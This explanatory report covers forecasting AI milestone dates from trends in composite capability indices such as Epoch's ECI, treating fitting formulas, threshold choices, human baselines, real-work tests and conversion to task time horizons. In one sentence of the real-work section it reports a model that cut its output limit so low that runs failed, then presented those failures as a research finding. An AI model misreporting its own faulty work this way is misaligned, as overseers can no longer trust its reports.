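# Forecasting AI milestone dates from trends in composite capability indices

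## How a capability index is computed and how its trend gives a date

A composite capability index gives each AI model a single score, computed from its results on many benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed scoring rule). The highest scores have climbed fairly steadily for years, and forecasters extend that trend to estimate when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing an expert's job or carrying out AI research without human help. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index.

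Epoch AI publishes the trend as well as the scores. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has computed its own version of the index for evaluations under its safety policy, according to an online note titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Most people who act on such forecasts work at neither organisation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the policy research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Their advice on using forecasts is mainly for US agencies, Congress and national security planners, who have to decide which contingency plans to write now and what evidence should make them reopen a plan. Some of those decisions don't depend on a date. For example, Sarma and colleagues would let workforce policy follow effects seen in the labour market, and would keep investing in innovation whatever the timeline.

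### Why one benchmark is not enough

In the scores that Epoch AI has collected, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on the 2024 and 2025 editions of OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a hard American competition paper. A forecaster using only GSM8K could have observed at most eight more percentage points of progress after GPT-4. The competition paper would not have helped either, because it could not separate GPT-4 from Meta's small Llama 3-8B, which also scored 1% despite having an ECI about nine points lower. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 87% on the competition paper, which left little room to measure further progress with it, and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

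GSM8K has saturated, meaning that scores bunch up near the maximum and no longer distinguish one model from another. Epoch AI says benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, and Sarma and colleagues write that leading ones often do so within two. Forecasting five years ahead therefore requires a measure that outlasts several generations of tests.

### The formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a measure by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses their formula for the ECI:

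score = σ(α(C − D))

Here "score" is the share of available marks a model should get on a benchmark. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

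On a benchmark with α = 2, a model with C − D = 0.5 has an expected score of σ(2 × 0.5) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, or 73%. That is 23 points more than the 50% expected when C = D. Raising C by another 0.5 adds 15 points, for a score of 88%, and a further 0.5 adds only 7, for 95%. Because of this saturation, a forecaster would rather extend the trend in C than the trend in the score.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks, with a shallow slope) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles, with a steep one). A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steeper slope makes similar models easier to tell apart, but it also means the benchmark stops being informative sooner as models improve.

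Researchers cannot observe C, D or α directly, so they look for the values of all three that best reproduce a table of benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, roughly a fifth of a complete table. The fit can still compare models that never took the same test if other scores link them. For example, GPT-4 has scores on GSM8K and the competition paper, and GPT-5 has scores on the competition paper and FrontierMath, so the competition paper links the easy test to the hard one. These links need informative scores, so Epoch AI now admits a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative about capability.

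The fit uses no release dates or figures for computing power, so if frontier scores follow a straight line over time, that trend is not built into the method. The fit also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they keep the assumption because it is simple and works tolerably. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounts for 71% of the variation in results on average. Some of the remaining variation reflects real specialisation, such as models that are better at coding and worse at tasks with images than their overall capability would suggest.

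### Where the numbers 130 and 150 come from

The scores alone don't determine where zero is on the capability scale or how large one unit is. Adding 10 to every capability C and every difficulty D leaves each C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Halving every C and D while doubling every α also leaves them the same, because α(C − D) doesn't change. All these versions fit the data equally well, so whoever builds the index has to choose a zero and a unit. The Celsius scale does this for temperature by setting the freezing point of water at 0 and its boiling point at 100.

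Ho and colleagues set their zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, and fixed the unit by giving that test a slope of 1. The result is the capability unit. For the ECI, Epoch AI chose two models as its reference points instead, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In capability units those models stand at 1.81 and 2.65. A gap of 0.84 units thus corresponds to 20 points, one unit is roughly 24 points, and

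ECI ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81).

The conversion holds up reasonably well on other models. GPT-4, at 1.60 units, converts to 125, compared with the 126.2 Epoch AI reported in September 2026. OpenAI's o3, at 2.51 units, converts to 146.7, compared with 147.1. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that old scores can shift a little whenever new results enter the fit, so exact agreement is not expected. Slopes are divided by the conversion factor instead of multiplied by it, so a slope of 2 per capability unit is about 0.08 per ECI point. WeirdML has this slope, which makes the worked example above close to a real case. A model 12 ECI points above WeirdML's difficulty should score about 73% on it.

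According to Epoch AI, an ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. In theory, a rise from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. The scale has no maximum.

Long extrapolation depends on that last property. The obvious alternative, an index that averages percentages, cannot exceed 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 7% on the competition paper and 1% on FrontierMath, for an average of 4. GPT-5, released less than fourteen months later, averaged 56. A straight line through the two averages, plotted by release date, passes 100 in July 2026. The forecaster would have to bend the line somewhere, with little evidence besides the ceiling to guide the choice. On the ECI, the same two models score 130 and 150, and the line can continue to 170 or 200.

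The scale has no upper limit, but high values are hard to measure. The formula predicts that a model at 190 would score 97% on WeirdML and a model at 200 would score 99%, a difference that noise in the results would easily hide. Epoch AI would need to add harder tests to place a model at 200 with any confidence, and the positions of those tests on the scale are also estimates. Values from different indices can't be compared directly. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 53 on its Intelligence Index in September 2026, while the same model has an ECI of 169.

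### From a trend to a date

A milestone's date depends only on the first model to reach it, so most models are irrelevant, including the small, cheap versions that developers release all the time. Forecasters therefore usually fit the trend to frontier models, meaning models that scored higher on the index at their release than every earlier model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1 in July 2026, was not a frontier model because Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 a month before.

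If the frontier rises in a straight line, the forecast is one division:

date = today + (threshold value − current value) / yearly growth

The threshold value is the index value that the forecaster takes to represent the milestone. Suppose it is 200, a round number that no model has reached. An index value of 200 has no agreed meaning, and nobody has shown that a model at that level could do an expert's job or automate research. It is used here only to show how far each choice moves a date.

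The current value is 174, the record that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set on 9 November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth at 14 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 26 points would take 26/14 = 1.86 years, so the frontier would reach 200 in October 2028, counting from early December 2026.

The date also depends on whether the projection starts from the record score or from the fitted line. Epoch AI's fitted line stood at 168.8 in early December, about five points below the record, and starting from it moves the date to February 2029. One reason to use the line is that a record-holder may owe part of its lead to luck in the measurement, and a single high score is weak evidence that the whole trend has moved. But if growth has quickened since September, the line is out of date and the record is the better starting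 point. Bogaart and colleagues raise the possibility that AI's own contributions to AI research are speeding up progress, and add that this score is only one data point.

In 2025, Ho and colleagues used the same arithmetic in reverse to forecast the value at a fixed date. They got about 4.4 capability units by October 2028, or roughly 192 ECI points. They called the forecast naive because a straight line doesn't account for what drives the trend. Slower growth in computing power would make the trend less steep, and AI systems that speed up AI research would make it steeper.

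An error in the current value or the threshold shifts the forecast date by the same amount however far away the threshold is. At 14 points a year, a one-point error shifts it by 26 days. An error in the growth rate shifts the date more when the threshold is further away, because the wait is the remaining distance divided by the growth rate. If true growth is a tenth lower than the estimate, the wait is about 11% longer. The table starts from 174 and varies growth by two points a year in either direction, an amount chosen only for illustration.

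| Threshold value | Points to go | Wait at 12 a year | Wait at 14 a year | Wait at 16 a year | Slowest minus fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 6 | 6 months | 5 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 200 | 26 | 26 months | 22 months | 19.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 250 | 76 | 76 months | 65 months | 57 months | 19 months |

The same disagreement about growth shifts the date by six weeks for a threshold of 180 points and by more than a year and a half for a threshold of 250. Slower growth also shifts the date more than faster growth does. For the 200-point threshold, growth that is two points a year slower delays the date by nearly four months, while growth that is two points faster brings it forward by less than three. A forecaster who is equally unsure in both directions about growth should therefore worry more that the central date is too early than that it is too late.

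The division is trivial, then, and the judgement goes into what the forecaster feeds it. The choices come in roughly this order:

1. Which index value stands for the milestone. At 14 points a year, moving the threshold by 14 points moves the date by a year.
2. Whether to convert index points into a more meaningful unit, such as the length of task a model can complete or the factor by which it speeds up research, and set the threshold there.
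3. Which models to fit, and over which years. Epoch AI found growth of only 6 points a year among models that do not reason at length before answering, and at that rate 200 is more than four years away.
4. What curve to draw. The formula above assumes a straight line, and an accelerating or flattening curve needs a different one.
5. Which version of the index to trust, since its benchmarks and its statistical method both change. Epoch AI's switch to a new method in November 2026 moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, or a little under a month in the running case.
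6. How wide a range to put around the date.

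## Deciding what index value would count as expert or transformative AI

The threshold of 200 in the running case was only a round number. A real forecast needs a reason for its threshold, and the index doesn't provide one. The ECI's two fixed points are both AI models, and nobody has established what score a model would need to replace a human worker such as an accountant.

An index that averages percentages has a maximum of 100, but reaching it would mean only that models had exhausted the tests the index currently contains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a test of coping with unfamiliar environments) and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. OpenAI describes these scores as the limit of what the tests can measure. An index averaging the three would have given the model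 99.3, yet a month later it fell well short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own staff's work.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. Benchmark builders often calibrate their tests to show progress over past models, so the scores don't measure how far a model is from a human professional. Builders also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. An index built from such benchmarks has the same problems.

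If the index rises 14 points a year, each ten-point difference in the threshold moves the forecast date by about eight and a half months. In the running example, a threshold of 190 gives a date of January 2028, and a threshold of 210 gives July 2029.

### Placing human experts on the scale

One way to set a threshold is to give experts the same benchmarks and place them on the scale as if they were models. Solving the formula for capability gives

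C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the expert's share of the available marks. The threshold would then refer to real people, and other researchers could repeat the measurement.

The result is sensitive to small scoring differences when people score near the top. On WeirdML, which has a slope of about 0.08 per ECI point, an expert who scores 90% would be 28 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one who scores 95% would be 37 points above it. A few wrong answer keys could account for that difference, which moves the forecast date by eight months. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of about 0.21, the same five percentage points change the result by only 3.5 index points. Human baselines are therefore most useful on benchmarks with steep slopes where experts still get many questions wrong.

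A bigger problem is that the formula gives each test-taker a single capability score. That works tolerably well for AI models, which tend to do poorly on the same benchmarks, but people have different strengths from the models. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart described tests that Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen had run on SpireClimb, a benchmark built on the strategy game *Slay the Spire*. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%. But on ARC-AGI-3, Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. In a comment that OpenAI published with the launch, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this effectively human parity.

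The two results imply very different ECI values for human performance. Astra has an ECI of 169, so ARC-AGI-3 would place the human baseline at about 169 or lower. The SpireClimb estimate depends on the slope. The top players would be about 16 points above Astra, at 185, if the game were as steep as ARC-AGI, and 42 points above, at 211, if it were as shallow as WeirdML. A card game would not be used to set a workplace threshold, but the same conflict will arise wherever different tasks are hard for people and for models.

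The forecaster also has to decide which people to test. A chemist may do well on the chemistry questions and badly on the law questions, while a panel that sends each question to a specialist would outscore any single person. For a milestone in one occupation, an index restricted to that field is a better guide, because the overall index may rank models in a different order. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166 overall in an earlier version of the ECI, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher for software engineering, at 167.

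### Counting jumps between known models

Ho and colleagues suggest reading distances on the scale as multiples of a familiar improvement, such as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That jump is 1.05 capability units, or about 24 ECI points. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was half a jump better than GPT-4. These multiples are easier to interpret than index points because many people have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 and have some sense of what changed between them.

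The next jump is harder to imagine. Ho and colleagues ask what tasks a system two jumps beyond the best current model could do, but they offer no answer, and they doubt how far such impressions can be trusted. The number of jumps also depends on which models are compared. Their forecast of 1.65 more capability units in three years equals three jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or two the size of the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Counting jumps also assumes that a point represents as large a gain high on the scale as it does lower down, which is part of the dispute over the shape of the curve.

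In August 2025, a forecaster might reasonably have guessed that GPT-5 could not do an expert's job but that a model one more jump ahead could, which would have put the threshold at 174. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached that score but did not meet Epoch AI's employee standard on any of the organisation's work tasks, so that threshold was too low, at least for that kind of work.

### Using the hardest benchmark

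Benchmarks also have positions on the index's scale, so a forecaster could use the difficulty of the hardest one as the threshold. This requires no human test-takers, and the hardest benchmarks often contain problems that only specialists can solve. But a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%, which is a low bar for competence. Requiring 80% raises the threshold by 6.5 points on ARC-AGI, where scores rise quickly with capability, and by 17.5 points on WeirdML, where they rise more slowly. If the index grows by 14 points a year, the forecast date moves back by about six months with ARC-AGI and 15 months with WeirdML.

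The difficulty estimate is also likely to be too high while the benchmark is new. Ho and colleagues point out that few models do well on the newest tests, so most scores lie on the flat part of the S-shaped curve. Large changes in difficulty barely affect the expected score there.

Suppose a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI has a true difficulty 20 points above the best model's capability. That model should score 1.4%. If the fit wrongly put the benchmark 40 points above the model, the expected score would be almost the same, at 0.02%. If it put the benchmark level with the model, the expected score would be 50%, far from the observed result. Because the fitting method penalises the square of each error, the penalty in this example is over a thousand times larger for the low estimate than for the high one. Difficulty estimates can therefore drift upwards with little effect on the fit.

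Low scores also provide little information about the slope. A model scoring 1% is 22 points short of the benchmark's difficulty if the slope matches ARC-AGI's, and 58 points short if it matches WeirdML's. That 36-point difference corresponds to more than two and a half years of progress. As better models start to score, the estimated difficulty usually falls, which makes the forecast date earlier even if the pace of AI progress hasn't changed.

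In 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models. FrontierMath's top tier was one of the hard tests in their comparison, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on it. If forecasters had used that tier as the threshold, they would have had to count the milestone as reached by September 2026.

### An index with human level at the top

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts by defining the top of its scale. A system scores 100% if it meets the paper's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues chose what to measure using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They divide intelligence into ten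 domains worth 10% each and adapt tests designed for people to measure them.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, distributed as follows.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
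| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

A straight line through the GPT-4 and GPT-5 totals, plotted by release date, reaches 100% in January 2029. The totals also imply an ECI threshold. GPT-5's total was 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4's, and its ECI score was 24 points higher. At that ratio, the remaining 43 percentage points would correspond to another 35 ECI points, which puts the threshold at about 185. At 14 points a year, the ECI frontier would reach that threshold in September 2027, sixteen months before the straight line's date. The two dates differ because the ECI frontier has risen faster since GPT-5 than it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

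Neither date deserves much trust, partly because the straight line rests on only two data points. GPT-5 also made no progress over GPT-4 in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, and those three domains hold 23 of the 43 missing points. Reading, writing and mathematics helped drive the earlier rise, but they already have full scores and can't raise the total further. Unless the three stalled domains start to improve, the total will stop at 77% even if every other domain is completed, and the line's projection of 100% will fail.

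Adding up domain scores also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes penalising uneven profiles, which lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to roughly 24%. Multiplying the domain scores together would be the most extreme penalty, and would give GPT-5 zero because it cannot store long-term memories. How much such a gap should count depends on the job. An assistant without long-term memory may still be an excellent translator, but it would make a poor project manager.

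*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the wider debate about general intelligence in AI has made little reference to research on human intelligence, where the term already has a definition. Hendrycks and colleagues are a partial exception because they start from that research. But psychologists infer general intelligence from how people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. A model with full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage doesn't follow the human pattern, so its total score may not mean what the same total would mean for a person.

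The scale from Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and they say it does not directly predict automation. It is a specification that people apply by hand rather than a fixed set of questions, which protects it from saturation but makes a long, consistent series of scores harder to collect. Even a reliable date for reaching 100% would be the date when AI matches an educated generalist, and an AI that could do an expert's job might come sooner or later.

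### Testing models on real work

Epoch AI has tried measuring the milestone directly by giving models the work its own staff do. Its researcher Anson Ho described an early attempt in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026). The AI failed every task, but Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Hong, Burnham and Bye expanded the exercise in October. They gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The researchers graded the output against a rubric of the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over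 to the model.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not put AI 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may be meeting the easier requirements first. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much. A manager would have rejected or returned each of these pieces of work.

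In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a further round on 17 November, again with six models graded by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the ECI. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

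The 17-point gap makes it hard to derive a threshold from these results. Between the two rounds, the leading Claude model gained 8 ECI points and 17 percentage points on the work tasks. At that rate it would reach 100% at an ECI of about 183, in July 2027. The corresponding OpenAI model gained about 5 ECI points and nothing on the work tasks, so at that rate it would never reach 100%. Some of the difference may be noise, since there are few tasks and human graders can vary. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, the average could stay below 100% while AI takes over more of the work.

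A test like this is still the best candidate for defining the milestone, because success means that an employer would use the output. But it covers only one employer, with high standards and unusual work. Other milestones need their own tests. For the automation of AI research, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

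### Whether to extrapolate at all

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, former Epoch AI researcher Erdil (2025) argues that long-range forecasts should start from the difficulty of the tasks that remain. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, but argues that it fails for tasks that AI cannot do at all. Those tasks matter most because Erdil expects them to provide most of AI's future economic gains.

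Past assessments of AI have missed capabilities it later gained. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules, and machine learning soon proved them wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do that didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Erdil finds the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of work that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of it would be profitable. That comes to less than 5% of all work, and it excludes tasks that AI learns to do later.

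Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a system with certain resources can do every cognitive task people do. AI developers can already match the brain's estimated computing power, the computation in 30 years of learning and, for most tasks, the amount of data, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10^45 operations, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics. Humanity has used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 operations on AI. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 to 19 factors of ten between that total and 10^45, and the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3 in 19 to 3 in 15, or 16% to 20%. Erdil lowers this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can trade one kind of computation for another.

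Extrapolators can reply that their method has a decent record. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* observes that extending a line on a graph works well enough to be a state-of-the-art way of forecasting AI. Using a composite index also avoids some of the mistakes Erdil describes, because it doesn't require assuming that future AI will do the same things as present AI, only better. New benchmarks enter the index as old ones saturate. GPT-4 failed almost all of the competition paper and GPT-5 solved most of it, and this new ability showed up in the index as part of a steady rise. Erdil's calculation rests on a very loose guess about how much computation the missing algorithm needs. Forecasters can check an index trend against each new model, but they have no similar way to test the brain estimate regularly.

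This is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't help set the threshold. A benchmark can inform the index only once models score above zero on it, and much of what experts do has no benchmark. The forecaster still has to judge how hard the remaining parts of the job are, as Erdil recommends. Epoch AI's essay, whose title refers to the US government's database of occupations, begins to do this for AI research. It divides the work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings would show which tasks stayed at zero while the index rose.

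### What the choice does to the date

The table applies the running case to the thresholds worked out above.

| Basis for the threshold | Threshold value | Date at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump above GPT-5 | 174 | Reached in November 2026 |
| Claude models' work scores, extended to 100% | 183 | July 2027 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' totals, extended to 100% | 185 | September 2027 |
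| Top *Slay the Spire* players, if the benchmark is steep | 185 | September 2027 |
| Two jumps above GPT-5 | 198 | August 2028 |
| Top *Slay the Spire* players, if the benchmark is shallow | 211 | July 2029 |
| Three jumps above GPT-5 | 222 | May 2030 |

The forecast dates for thresholds not yet reached span almost three years, while varying growth between 12 and 16 points a year moved the date for a threshold of 200 by only six and a half months. Effort spent refining the growth rate is therefore less useful than effort spent choosing a threshold more carefully than by picking a round number.

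None of these values is good enough to use alone. For expert-level work, a sensible procedure is to name a test that an employer would accept, choose a range of index values at which a model might pass it, and convert that range into a range of dates. A range of 183 to 211 gives July 2027 to July 2029. If a model reaches 183 and still fails, the forecaster should raise the bottom of the range, just as the results for Fable 5.2 ruled out 174 as the value for Epoch AI's work.

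Transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is harder to match to an index value. Its arrival depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what AI can do, and employers need time to reorganise around a new system. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effects to grow as models cross the 100% line on more tasks, so there may be no single crossing to forecast. Any index value the forecaster chooses gives a date for the capability, and adoption takes additional time. Instead of choosing an index value directly, some forecasters define the milestone by the length of task AI can complete or by how much it speeds up research.

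## Converting index points into task length or research speed

The forecaster extends the index to a future date, then uses a second fitted formula to convert the index value into hours of work or a speed-up factor. "Six months of work" is easier to argue about than "190 points" because an employer knows what a six-month project involves. However, the conversion adds its own errors to the forecast.

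Forecasters usually convert index points into time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures these by timing people on a set of tasks and then giving models the same tasks. A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take people two hours. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering.

### From capability to hours of work

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons for the same models and arrived at

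time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability in the paper's own units. For GPT-5, with C = 2.65, the formula gives 181 minutes. METR measured 137, according to the results that a forum user quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The formula gives 108 minutes for both o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which METR measured at 92 and 110.

The time horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit gain in capability, or about 4.5 ECI points, so if capability grows by 14 ECI points a year, the horizon doubles every 3.8 months. METR's own plot showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

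The horizons below come from combining the formula with the conversion from capability units to ECI points. A working week is 40 hours, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| ECI | Frontier reaches it | Predicted 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | June 2024 | 8 minutes |
| 150 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| 174 | November 2026 | 125 hours (3 working weeks) |
| 185 | September 2027 | 690 hours (17 working weeks) |
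| 200 | October 2028 | 7,000 hours (3.5 working years) |

The last three rows lie beyond any model in the 2025 fit.

One reason to use an index instead of extending METR's horizons directly is that an index can remain useful after any one set of tasks becomes too easy. METR's set is running short of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had estimated the human time for many of those instead of measuring it. By the formula above, the 95% interval spans 16 ECI points, or 14 months of progress.

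### The projection for October 2028

Ho and colleagues used the formula to convert their forecast of about 4.4 capability units by October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They don't say whether a week means 40 working hours or 168 calendar hours, which changes the forecast in hours by a factor of about four.

The published figures in weeks count all 168 hours of each week, as the 95% interval shows. The estimate of frontier growth was 0.55 units a year, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Starting from GPT-5, three years of growth at those two limits gives 4.00 and 4.66 units. With a 168-hour week, the formula converts these to 2.6 and 30 weeks, which match the published figures exactly. Seventeen such weeks contain 2,856 hours, which is 71 40-hour working weeks, or well over a year of full-time work for one person.

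Reading the 17 weeks as working weeks would put that milestone at about 185 ECI points instead of the roughly 194 required for the intended horizon. At 14 points a year, this mistake would make the forecast date eight months earlier, September 2027 instead of May 2028.

The central figure of 17 weeks is harder to reproduce. The rise is 1.65 units in the paper's text and 1.8 in its chart, and neither value produces that figure.

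| Input | Capability in October 2028 | Weeks of 168 hours | Weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 plus 1.65 units | 4.30 | 8 | 33 |
| The total stated in the text | 4.40 | 11 | 48 |
| GPT-5 plus 1.8 units | 4.45 | 14 | 58 |
| Capability needed for 17 weeks | 4.51 | 17 | 71 |

The top and bottom rows differ by only 0.21 units, about four months of progress, but that difference more than doubles the horizon. The paper also gives two doubling times, about five months in the text and about four in a footnote, and the footnote's arithmetic is correct (4.1 months). Over three years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 150 if it doubled every five months, and about 440 if it doubled every 4.1 months.

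This doesn't undermine the capability forecast, but anyone quoting a horizon from a two-step forecast should redo the conversion and state the horizon in hours. The published interval is also too narrow, because it includes uncertainty about growth but treats the conversion formula as exact.

### How errors build up over two steps

The wait for a given time horizon is

wait in years = ln(H / H₀) / (b × g)

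where H is the horizon that stands for the milestone, H₀ is today's horizon, b is the rise in the logarithm of the horizon per ECI point (0.155 in the 2025 formula) and g is the yearly growth in ECI points. Going from 125 hours to 7,000 takes 22 months at 14 points a year, the same as going from 174 points to 200.

Because b and g are multiplied together, their errors compound. If both are 10% too high, the true wait is 21% longer than forecast, or about 27 months. If the errors are independent, they will sometimes cancel, so 10% uncertainty in each gives about 14% uncertainty in the wait. Overestimating today's horizon by a factor of two makes the forecast date 3.8 months too early.

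If Epoch AI rescaled the index so that every gap between scores doubled, g would double and b would halve, so the forecast date would not change. This only works if b and g come from the same version of the index, so a forecaster should not combine b from an old version with g from a new one.

The main evidence for b is the fit to METR's results. Ho and colleagues fitted the line on about 60% of the models that METR had tested and checked it on the others. They report an R² of 0.85, meaning capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reached 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. Oddly, SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, predicted horizons on software tasks less accurately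 than using no benchmark at all.

An R² of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it seems, because capability and time horizon both rose over the period, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate. Release date alone might have predicted the horizons nearly as well. The R² also describes only models within the range of the data, and the forecast goes far outside that range. The scale rises by 1.25 units from Claude 2 to GPT-5, and the 2028 projection is another 1.75 units above GPT-5.

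There is reason to doubt that the slope holds at longer horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose in close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

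Many of the models behind the 2025 formula had horizons in that flat stretch. By the formula, the stretch runs from about 1.4 to 2.2 units, most of the way from Claude 2 to GPT-5. A line fitted partly through this easy stretch will be too steep for what comes after. If the true slope above GPT-5 were 3.0 instead of 3.69, a model at 200 points would have a horizon of about 1,650 hours instead of 7,000, and the 7,000-hour horizon would arrive ten months later. The formula overestimates the horizons of GPT-5 and o3, which is consistent with too steep a slope, but two models are weak evidence.

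### Choosing the threshold in hours

A milestone forecast still needs a threshold after index points are converted into another unit. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a milestone called the automated coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon required for this milestone from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold cut corresponds to 7 ECI points, or six months.

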